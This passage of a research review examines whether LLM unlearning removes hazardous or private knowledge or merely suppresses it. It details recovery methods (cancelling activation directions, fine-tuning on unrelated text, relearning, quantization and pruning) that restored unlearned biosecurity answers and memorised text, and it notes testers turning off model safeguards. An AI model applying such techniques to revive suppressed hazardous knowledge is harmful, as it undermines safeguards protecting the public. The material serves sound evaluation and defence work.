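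The researchers calculated the change as an average and applied it to every question, so it is very unlikely to have supplied more than a thousand separate answers. Recovering answers this way is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge was not removed, but failing to recover them may only mean that the suppression involves several directions or that the researcher chose the wrong one. For NPO, cancelling directions raised the score to 45.1%, but fine-tuning raised it to 52.7%, so cancelling directions had missed some of the remaining knowledge.

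Removing selected weights gave similar evidence. Łucki and colleagues looked for weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for a general academic test, and set them to zero. In the RMU model, these were 0.9% of the weights. Removing them raised the score on hazardous knowledge by 24 points, so they seem to have been blocking the knowledge rather than storing it.

LUNAR, a more recent method, produces behavior closer to the denials in chat models. It retrains a single matrix so that questions about the material to be forgotten lead to activations that normally produce an answer such as "I don't know". An independent experimenter applied it to a Llama-2-7B model that had learned the details of invented legal contracts. After unlearning, the model gave the right answer about 5% of the time. When the experimenter compared the weights with those from before unlearning and cancelled the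 main direction of the change, the model answered every question correctly.

The experimenter then tried to recover the answers without using the original weights. At each of the 32 layers, they compared the model's average activations on questions it declined with those on questions it answered. The difference was by far the largest at layer 22, where LUNAR had made its change, so this comparison was enough to locate the mechanism behind the denials. Partly cancelling the difference at that layer raised the share of correct answers to 45%, but cancelling it by other amounts produced nonsense or plausible but wrong answers.

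In a further test on LUNAR, the experimenter rewarded the model for answers that resembled the correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 5% to 60%. This result doesn't count as recovery, because the model could have learned some of the correct answers from the rewards by trial and error.

### Retraining on something else

Fine-tuning tests avoid that problem if the new examples contain neither the missing facts nor any clues to them. Łucki and colleagues used examples from WMDP's retain set, which covers general biology. Fine-tuning on ten of them raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 61.6%, recovering 92% of what it had lost. Correcting for guessing wouldn't change this share, because the correction scales all the differences between scores by the same factor. General ability fell by less than two points. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples restored the full score in all three models.

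Jang and colleagues had tried about 20 kinds of prompt on the same public RMU model, and the share of questions it seemed able to answer never rose above about 11%. With the same correction, the share was 49% after ten examples of general biology. An evaluator using only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model had lost almost everything, when most of the knowledge was still in its weights. So a fact may remain in a model even if the model doesn't produce it under any persona, language or wording that an evaluator tries.

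General biology is still fairly close to hazardous biology. In 2026, another researcher used a much more distant subject, school mathematics, in a study of six unlearned checkpoints (saved copies) of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All six had been trained to unlearn WMDP's biosecurity material, but with different methods. Two of the methods combined RMU or NPO with ILU, which is meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The original model scored 73.2% on the hazardous biology questions.

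The researcher first checked whether refusal was hiding the knowledge. This required a direction that reliably controlled refusal, which existed in only one checkpoint, RMU with ILU. Cancelling that direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on the biology questions didn't improve. The 95% confidence interval excluded any gain larger than 1.4 percentage points.

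Something other than refusal therefore kept that score low by reducing the model's ability to choose the right option. This fits the earlier finding that models rarely refuse when they only have to choose an answer letter.

The other five checkpoints didn't allow a clean test. In the plain RMU model, cancelling the direction only partly stopped refusals. IDK+AP, the model trained to say "I don't know", already refused none of the harmful test requests, compared with 98% for the original Llama. The remaining three wrote such incoherent text that the researcher couldn't interpret their refusal rates. Unlearning had apparently disrupted refusal as a side effect.

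Next, the researcher cancelled a direction tied to the forgotten subject, again taken from the difference between the original and unlearned models. The share of the gap that this recovered in the RMU model was

(53.9 − 28.0) / (73.2 − 28.0) = 25.9 / 45.2 = 57%

Cancelling random directions had no comparable effect. Finally, the researcher fine-tuned each checkpoint on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the results of both tests. It lists the starting scores from the first test, and those from the second differ by at most 0.3 points.

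| Method | Biology score at the start | After cancelling the direction | Share of the gap recovered | Biology score after mathematics training | General academic test, before and after that training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% | 69.5% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% | 57.8% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% | 49.3% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| IDK+AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% | 40.4% | 47.3%, 41.1% |
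| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 26.4% | no confirmed recovery | | 54.1% | 24.9%, 54.7% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | no confirmed recovery | | 44.3% | 54.7%, 57.1% |

Retraining the RMU model on school mathematics raised its score from 28.1% to 69.5%, almost back to the original, even though school mathematics doesn't contain facts about dangerous pathogens. ILU reduced the recovery but didn't prevent it.

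The IDK+AP model recovered the least, but it had also lost much of its general ability. It scored 47.3% on the academic test at the start, 15 points below the RMU model, and its score fell further during the mathematics training. A damaged model may be unable to use facts that its weights still encode, so this result doesn't show that training a model to say "I don't know" removes knowledge more thoroughly than RMU does.

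The gradient-ascent model's academic score rose by about 30 points during the mathematics training, and its biology score rose by almost as much. The researcher attributes this to a general repair of the model, which is probably right. Either the biology facts were still in the model and the repair made them usable again, or the repaired model worked out many answers from ordinary biology, which is possible on a multiple-choice test.

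Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate how usable the recovered knowledge is. The researcher asked the two RMU models to write out answers to questions where cancelling the direction had changed their choice. In the plain RMU model, 40% of the sampled answers gave reasoning that supported the correct option. Another 23% didn't support the option the model had picked, and the remaining 37% were contradictory or incoherent. For RMU with ILU, 47% of the answers gave reasoning that supported the correct option.

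Part of the problem existed before the intervention. On questions that the models had answered correctly throughout, only 60% to 63% of answers had sound reasoning. The original Llama contradicted itself in about 7% of answers, so unlearning had evidently damaged the models' explanations in general, though the samples were small. Similarly, when Łucki and colleagues recovered answers with automatically found prefixes, some prefixes restored fluent conversation but not accuracy, and the highest-scoring ones didn't always restore fluency. The facts were still in the weights, but someone who recovered them with these methods would not necessarily get a usable explanation.

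### Testing on facts that the retraining left out

Retraining on mathematics can fail if the suppression responds only to hazardous subjects. Training on the forgotten material itself should be a stronger test, but the model might then relearn the answers. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by using facts that don't reveal one another.

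They begin with an exact definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should look the same, apart from random variation, as they would have if the true year had been 1949. In symbols, with θ for the weights before unlearning, U for the unlearning process and Y for the answer,

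I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. When it is zero, no method could recover the year from the weights. The definition works only for facts that one can't guess from other knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They make the model unlearn 785 facts, then retrain it on 628 of them and test it on the other 157. They repeat this with a different split and average the results. The 628 facts give no information about the other 157, so a model that had lost all 785 should still have to guess on the test. If the model had only learned to withhold facts of this kind, retraining on some of them should help it give the rest.

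The facts came from four sources: dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects with little overlap, WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed, and random birthdays for invented people. Llama-3-8B knew the first three kinds from pre-training, but the researchers had to teach it the birthdays. They tried to remove the facts using RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on incorrect answers. They used ordinary prose for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

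They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on other material. Even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, retraining brought back much of the knowledge of dates.

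The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, so it overstates how much knowledge a low-scoring model has kept. Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, a recovery rate of 88%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 60% and about 49%, so the unlearned model has kept 81% of the knowledge. This is somewhat lower, but it still shows that unlearning left most of the facts in the model.

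As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. Its best score on the test birthdays was 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%, so the retraining had supplied little or no information about them. After unlearning with gradient ascent or incorrect answers, the recovery rate for birthdays was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all of the birthdays, guessing alone would produce a recovery rate of about 25%, so these two methods may have removed most of what it had learned. The recovery rate after RMU was again high.

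This supports the earlier worry that tests on freshly taught facts, such as those about TOFU's fictional writers, make unlearning look more effective than it is on facts from pre-training. However, Deeb and Roger tried only one set of freshly taught facts.

They also checked whether their test could detect hidden knowledge that was certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. This left the first half, where the birthdays were stored, unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on others the model was meant to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the other unlearned ones to 83%.

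If this test fails to recover facts, that is therefore some evidence that they were removed, but not proof. If training blocked each fact in a different part of the model, retraining the model on one fact would not unblock another. The test is also hard to apply to a skill such as programming, which can't be split into independent facts.

### Jogging a model's memory

Someone who wants to recover unlearned material may have none of the forget set but plenty of public text on related subjects. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether training on such text would be enough. For hazardous biology, they used general information from public articles that didn't directly answer any test question. They asked 70 open questions and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning. Unlearning with gradient ascent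 lowered its score to 1.27, and training on the articles raised it to 6.2. With NPO, the score fell to 1.29 and rose to 4.97 after the same training.

A score above the original suggests that the new training did more than restore old knowledge. It may have taught the model some relevant background or made it more willing to attempt an answer. The judge's score also reflects how relevant an answer is to the question, and a relevant answer can be wrong.

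An experiment with *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* is more convincing. The researchers had Llama-2-7B memorise an excerpt from the book and then unlearn it. They gave the model the first half of 15 short passages and measured how closely its continuations matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.84 before unlearning and 0.19 after unlearning with gradient ascent. Training the model on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the excerpt, raised it to 0.78. When the researchers used NPO to unlearn the excerpt instead, the same training raised the score from 0.03 to 0.72. General facts can't teach a model the exact wording of a passage, so the wording must have survived in the weights.

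To see when this works, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of English first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists. They retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and checked whether it would add "Mark". When the pair appeared seven times in each original list, the model produced it in 8% of tests after seven training steps, 48% after twelve and 100% after seventeen. When the pair appeared only once, the model never produced it.

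The choice of text mattered too. Lists of women's names restored the pair 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%. Relearning therefore works best on facts that the model associates strongly with something in the new text. A person's address that appeared once in the training data might be too weakly associated to come back, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that it had been removed.

The result can also depend on the kind of question. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but couldn't get it to complete sentences from the forgotten material. Some models fail to relearn because unlearning has damaged their general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports the same relearning test on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 points on hazardous questions. Three versions whose general abilities had collapsed, including one trained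 with plain gradient ascent, regained about one point at most. An evaluator who looked only at resistance to relearning would have ranked these three as the most successful.

### Recovery through compression

Compressing a model can restore facts without any training data. Developers often shrink a model by quantization, which rounds its weights to a small set of values. At 4 bits, each weight in a block can take only 16 values. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that 4-bit quantization brought back much of what a model had supposedly unlearned.

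The likely reason is that unlearning changes most weights very little. Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.01, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.0321 to 0.0334. Both round to 0.03, so quantization erases the change. Quantization also makes the rest of the model slightly less accurate, but a fact that depends on many weights can survive that.

A later experiment repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with TOFU's fictitious authors and added pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer about the forgotten authors. That probability was 0.992 before unlearning and 0.104 in a retain-only reference model.

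| Method | After unlearning | 4-bit quantization | Smallest 20% of weights set to zero | Smallest 30% set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.028 | 0.672 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.210 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.649 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Before compression, all three models gave the correct answer a lower probability than the reference did, so they appeared to have forgotten everything. After 4-bit quantization, residual access for RMU was (0.649 − 0.104) / (0.992 − 0.104), or 61%. After the heavier pruning, residual access was about 94% for all three methods. Quantization to 8 bits, which rounds much more finely, made almost no difference.

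SimNPO withstood pruning longest, and it changed the weights two to four times as much as the other methods did. GradDiff had made many of its largest changes to weights that were already close to zero, which pruning removes first. General ability stayed about the same or improved, so the usual checks on a compressed model would not have revealed the problem.

Neither form of compression can add information about an invented author, so the objections about leaked answers don't apply. A positive result is about as clear as such evidence gets. A negative result shows little, because a developer can suppress a fact without removing it by making changes to the weights that are large enough to survive rounding.

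### Methods meant to survive retraining

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed work up to mid-2026 and found no family of methods that made a model equivalent to one retrained without the data it was meant to forget. Several newer methods do make the forgotten knowledge harder to recover.

One of them, PARS by Reisizadeh and colleagues, trains probes at several layers during unlearning to extract the forgotten answers, while training the model to defeat those probes. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned model on a small part of a forget set of news articles. Compared with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist relearning, PARS left 61% less verbatim text recoverable, but the score for knowledge of the articles' content was only 19% lower. Since PARS trains against probes, success against similar probes is weaker evidence than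 success against retraining.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) offers the clearest comparison because it put a reference model trained only on the retain set through the same relearning. The researchers fine-tuned every model on a random tenth of the forget set, then measured how much of an answer's opening each model needed to reproduce the rest. NPO combined with their method of updating whole weight matrices stayed close to the reference throughout, while RMU with ordinary updates rebounded sharply. If an unlearned model relearns no faster than one that never had the material, the test provides no evidence of hidden knowledge.

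Without that reference, the results are hard to interpret. *BLADE* (2026) fine-tuned its model on the whole forget set and reports that its performance suffered. But this training supplies the answers, so even a model that had forgotten them would improve. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned with a method called DareU relearned TOFU's fictional authors more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training. It still relearned them faster than a model retrained from scratch without them, which suggests that some knowledge remained.

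Both tests also used TOFU's authors, whom the models had only recently been taught about. *Unlearning That Lasts* instead introduces a set of lesser-known facts that models already know from pre-training, and reports that its method, JensUn, resists relearning from harmless text better than earlier methods.

Some methods make fine-tuning itself less effective, which can also look like removal of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise. They recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model, but had to try many more learning rates and training lengths than for the other methods.

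## Judging claims that a model lacks hazardous or private knowledge

When a developer says that a model can't help build a weapon, or no longer holds somebody's home address, the claim may be only about how the Assistant replies, or it may be about what the weights contain, which is much harder to show. How much the developer needs to show depends on who will have access to the model and what they could do with it.

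### Four claims of increasing strength

A hosted service runs the model on the company's computers, and users can only send it prompts. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can copy and alter the model. The table lists four claims a developer might make, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Where it may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant won't say it | Repeated ordinary questions, with a count of the answers that contain the fact | A hosted service where the main worry is accidental disclosure |
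| No tested prompt obtains it | Other personas, languages, scripts and wordings, automated searches for prompts, and a comparison with guessing | A hosted service with determined users, if the company also monitors use |
| Nobody with the weights can restore it cheaply | Fine-tuning on related and unrelated text, changes to the activations, and compression, with the cost of each attempt | Downloadable weights, if the cost would deter the people of concern |
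| The model never learned it | Records of the training data, checks on what the filters missed, and results that match a model without the material | Either setting, unless users can supply the missing material themselves |

Even a long series of failed prompts is only limited evidence that a model lacks a fact. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to obtain the fact and all fail. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1%, but a service that receives 100,000 similar questions might still disclose the fact up to 1,000 times. The calculation also assumes that users ask in the same ways as the testers. For example, an evaluator who didn't try adding meaningless Hindi text to an English question would have badly underestimated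 how much knowledge the ELM model retained.

A claim that knowledge can't easily be recovered from downloadable weights needs a figure, such as a number of training steps or hours of computing, and should be tested with more than one kind of retraining. Fan and colleagues found that methods that lower the probability of the unwanted text generally held up better when the model was retrained on part of the forgotten material, while methods that disturb the activations held up better under training on unrelated tasks. The second result fits poorly with the experiment in which training on school mathematics restored nearly all of an RMU model's lost score, so a developer can't assume that the type of method predicts how a particular model will behave.

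Shankar and colleagues also match the strength of a claim to the threat. For copyrighted text, they consider a blocked output enough because the usual complaint is word-for-word copying. For memorised personal data, they ask for a change in the model's internal representations. For hazardous knowledge, they require true forgetting, meaning a model equivalent to one retrained without the material. That standard makes sense for weights that anyone can download, but it seems too strict to apply to every hosted service. Shankar and colleagues accept that blocking outputs stops casual users who can only send prompts, though not someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works.

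### Three levels of evaluation

Lizzo and Heck separate two things that a privacy claim might mean. Behavioural forgetting means that a model appears to have forgotten on a particular set of test questions. Information inaccessibility means that nobody can recover the information by any method in a specified family. Since it depends on which methods the family includes, a developer can't claim it without listing them. They propose three levels of evaluation, each more demanding than the last:

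- **In-distribution forgetting.** The tester uses the original examples and questions from the benchmark. Most published evaluations stop here.
- **Access-path generalization.** The tester keeps the meaning of the question but changes its form, for instance by rewording it, translating it or using another script.
- **Adversarial recoverability.** The tester tries to get the information back with deliberately constructed prompts, extraction techniques or retraining.

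Lizzo and Heck's own model passed in English and failed in Devanagari Hindi, so it met the standard for in-distribution forgetting but not the one for access-path generalization. They anticipate the objection that wider testing takes too many resources, and reply that a limited test is fine if the developer claims only what it supports, which is success on one benchmark. They also want benchmark results to list which routes to the information the testers tried.

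The level for adversarial recovery combines attacks that require different kinds of access. Anyone with an account can write an elaborate prompt, but only someone with the weights or a service that allows fine-tuning can retrain the model. A company that hosts its model could therefore need different results at this level from a company that publishes its weights, and a single pass mark would not show that difference.

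Lizzo and Heck say that such testing "cannot certify deletion". Tests can't cover recovery methods that nobody has invented yet. A positive control like Deeb and Roger's, which used facts known to still be in the weights, only partly makes up for this.

### Measuring ability with the safeguards off

Refusals make a test of ability hard to interpret. For example, a hypothetical model might be able to complete 80% of the tasks in a hacking test but refuse half of them. If the refusals fell evenly across the tasks, it would score 40%, the same as a less capable model that attempted everything.

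Government testers faced this problem when they compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with American models. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation disabled system-level safeguards on the closed-weight American models to reduce refusals and measure the models' full capabilities. The public versions have these safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so leaving the American safeguards on would have meant comparing Kimi K3's ability with the American models' willingness.

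The testers found that Kimi K3 was clearly weaker. In a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

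Developers also have a practical reason to measure ability separately. A safeguard can fail if someone finds a way around it, misconfigures it, or steals the model's weights. The developer then needs to know what the model could do without it. The same measurement helps the developer decide how strong the safeguards should be.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes several company statements from 2025 that follow this reasoning. Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Neither company had proved that its model was dangerous in this way. Both put the burden of proof on the claim that the ability was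 missing, and a model's refusals would not have met that burden.

Turning off the safeguards around a model leaves its weights unchanged, so the model may still refuse as it was trained to. If a developer has applied unlearning, the model can score low even when it refuses nothing. Cancelling refusal in the RMU model combined with ILU did not improve its answers to hazardous biology questions. To find the most an unlearned model could do, a tester therefore also has to try to reverse the unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues point out that even a determined attempt gives only a lower bound on what someone else might get out of the model.

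### Training without the material

A model that never trained on the material comes closest to truly lacking the knowledge. To build one, O'Brien and colleagues removed from the training data documents about the kind of biology that WMDP tests. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then searched every training document for those terms. Their strict filter removed any document containing at least two of the terms, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless, which lowered the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training required.

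The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions, repeating some of the remaining text to keep the totals equal.

Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the ordinary WMDP biology test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology.

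The researchers mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions more than filtering did. But when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary text from Wikipedia, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. One would expect this result if the filtered models had never learned the material and circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

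Retraining on the hazardous material is a different test because it teaches the model the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the forget set for up to 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training. The protection is still limited in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think collecting good text would be harder for an attacker. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for producing WMDP's datasets and questions, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

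The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training text, reasoning that a misinformed model would be less useful than an ignorant one. It didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biological language and made guessing easier.

### Filtering single words

Filtering out whole documents removes harmless text and can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise ordinary page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in a large collection of educational web pages. One version of the method kept those tokens in the model's input but did not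 train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder.

The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much the filter held a model back by asking how little computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = computing used for the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same result

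For the largest model, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model with less than one seven-thousandth as much training. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, though even the largest was far smaller than current commercial models.

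The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their free-form answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. The filtered models were also ten times more resistant to fine-tuning attacks than a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. A model can therefore refuse to discuss a subject it knows almost nothing about. An evaluator could be wrong to take a refusal as a sign of hidden knowledge, or a denial as a sign of ignorance.

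Filters also miss some documents, and a capable model may learn from a few examples that slip through. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short phrases scattered through English pages. So a list of removed documents is not enough to show that a model never learned a subject. The developer also has to check what remained and test the finished model.

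### When the prompt supplies what training left out

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, because the training had disrupted their ability to use information about the subject as well as their ability to recall it. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected better than either alone, but no method worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

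O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right abstract could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is right for a single question, but less reassuring for a model that can search hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together, which a quiz with the answer in the prompt doesn't measure. O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage for hosted services. A company could train a model without the hazardous material and connect it to a database of that material only for users it trusts.

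The limit matters for how developers word their claims. Saying that a model never learned something describes only its weights. A chatbot with a search tool may still provide the information, and a test with the tool switched off wouldn't reveal this.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the difference between facts and skills

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights within two weeks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so comparing the two versions can show how much difference the cuts made.

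| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score was 57.2 points above Kimi K3's. With them, it was 47.7 points above, so the released model kept 83% of the improvement. The cuts look more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves about four out of five tasks, so it has not lost the ability.

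Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability grow steadily with training and attributed this to security content in the general training text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both, but the model had already been through a lot of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the training text from the start.

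The later start is probably only part of the explanation. Facts about a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, and a model can't easily work them out from the rest of biology. Breaking into software, however, takes much the same understanding of code as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep that understanding. Its test also gave the model the program's source code and a hint, so some of the specialised information came with the task. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of K3's earlier training on the remaining score from that of general coding skill. To find out, Moonshot would have to filter a model's training data from the beginning.

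Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a comparison with what other models can already do. Moonshot doesn't claim that the model lacks hacking knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that by Moonshot's count DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The comparison may justify a release, but it doesn't support any of the four claims about missing knowledge.

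Kimi K3's results also show how much the choice of test matters. Moonshot's test required the model to run its own code on the target, and K3 succeeded a third of the time. When UK AISI and CAISI tested for the same outcome on different software, K3 never achieved it. A developer who had only the second result might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

### Erasure under European data-protection law

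A developer may have a legal duty to do more than stop the Assistant from revealing personal information. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. That right covers a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data in the legal sense.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, declined to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Assessors must consider all the means that the developer or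 anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

By this standard, blocking outputs isn't enough on its own to make a model anonymous. It reduces what people can get through ordinary queries, but someone might still extract information from the weights. If the weights are public, the means that people are reasonably likely to use presumably include a short round of fine-tuning, which has restored unlearned material in several experiments. The company has a better argument for a hosted model, since outsiders can't access the weights, but the test also covers what the company itself could extract.

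The Board mentioned output filters as one measure that can reduce the risk to individuals when a company argues that it has a legitimate interest in using their data. Whether the company has erased anything is a separate question. Where a company has processed data unlawfully, the authorities can order it to erase part of the training data or, in some cases, the model itself. The opinion sets no score that would prove that one person's information is gone from the weights, so passing a benchmark such as TOFU is not enough to show this.

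*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which calls for technical validation of the re-identification tests under the Board's anonymisation guidelines, compares the original data, D, with D′, the same data without one person's records. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether that person's records were in D, and so learns something about the person even without recovering any details. A model trained on D′ serves the same purpose as a retain-only reference model, because it shows what an attacker could infer about somebody who was never in the data. The paper also treats handing over a trained model and allowing queries to it as separate kinds of release, because each gives the recipient different opportunities to identify people.

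Because membership alone can be revealing, the nonsense that some unlearned models write about erased people is a privacy problem in itself.

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by removing personal data before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicated text, because models tend to memorise repeated passages, and scrubbing sensitive personal details from all of the pre-training data. A model trained this way is more likely to lack the information than one that has undergone unlearning. But if someone asks for their data to be removed after training, the company has to retrain the model or rely on unlearning, which may not remove the information.

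### The case for suppression

Much of the evidence against unlearning comes from people who had the model's weights. Users of a hosted service don't have them, and the company can watch for suspicious prompts, close accounts and update its defences. Baptista notes that a developer can do much less of this once other people have copied the weights.

A simple calculation shows why monitoring matters. Suppose each attempt to get around a block succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads the company to close the account with probability d. A user who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

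P = p / (p + d − pd)

If p is 1% and the company catches no failed attempts, d is zero and P is 1, so a user who keeps trying always succeeds eventually. If the company catches one failed attempt in ten, P falls to 0.01 / 0.109, or about 9%, which makes the same imperfect block a serious obstacle. Someone who can open 20 accounts still has about an 85% chance of succeeding with at least one of them, so the benefit of monitoring depends on how hard it is to get a new account.

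The calculation also assumes that every user must find their own method. Once someone publishes a prompt that works, p is close to 1 for everyone until the company blocks it. Rathi and Radford argue that even the classifiers that companies place around their hosted models fall to attacks that are easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues think that classifiers can greatly reduce successful attacks, though they are unlikely to stop all of them. The protection that suppression provides therefore depends on how quickly the company notices a new attack and how much harm a single success could do.

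Defenders of suppression can also question whether the recovered knowledge is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP doesn't measure the ability to cause biological harm, which may require other skills, such as interpreting images and using tools. In one experiment, cancelling a direction restored multiple-choice scores, but fewer than half of the sampled explanations supported the correct option.

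This is a good reason not to equate a recovered quiz score with practical help, but it applies equally to the low score the developer reported after unlearning. A company can't offer 28% on WMDP as evidence that its model is safe and then dismiss a recovery to 65% on the grounds that WMDP doesn't measure danger. To find out whether the model can give practical help, testers would need to reverse the suppression and then give the model longer, more realistic tasks with proper controls.

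The argument is even weaker for private information. One recovered fact contributes little to a hazardous project that may need hundreds of correct steps, but a home address or a medical diagnosis is a single fact, and a user who obtains it has everything the block was meant to protect.
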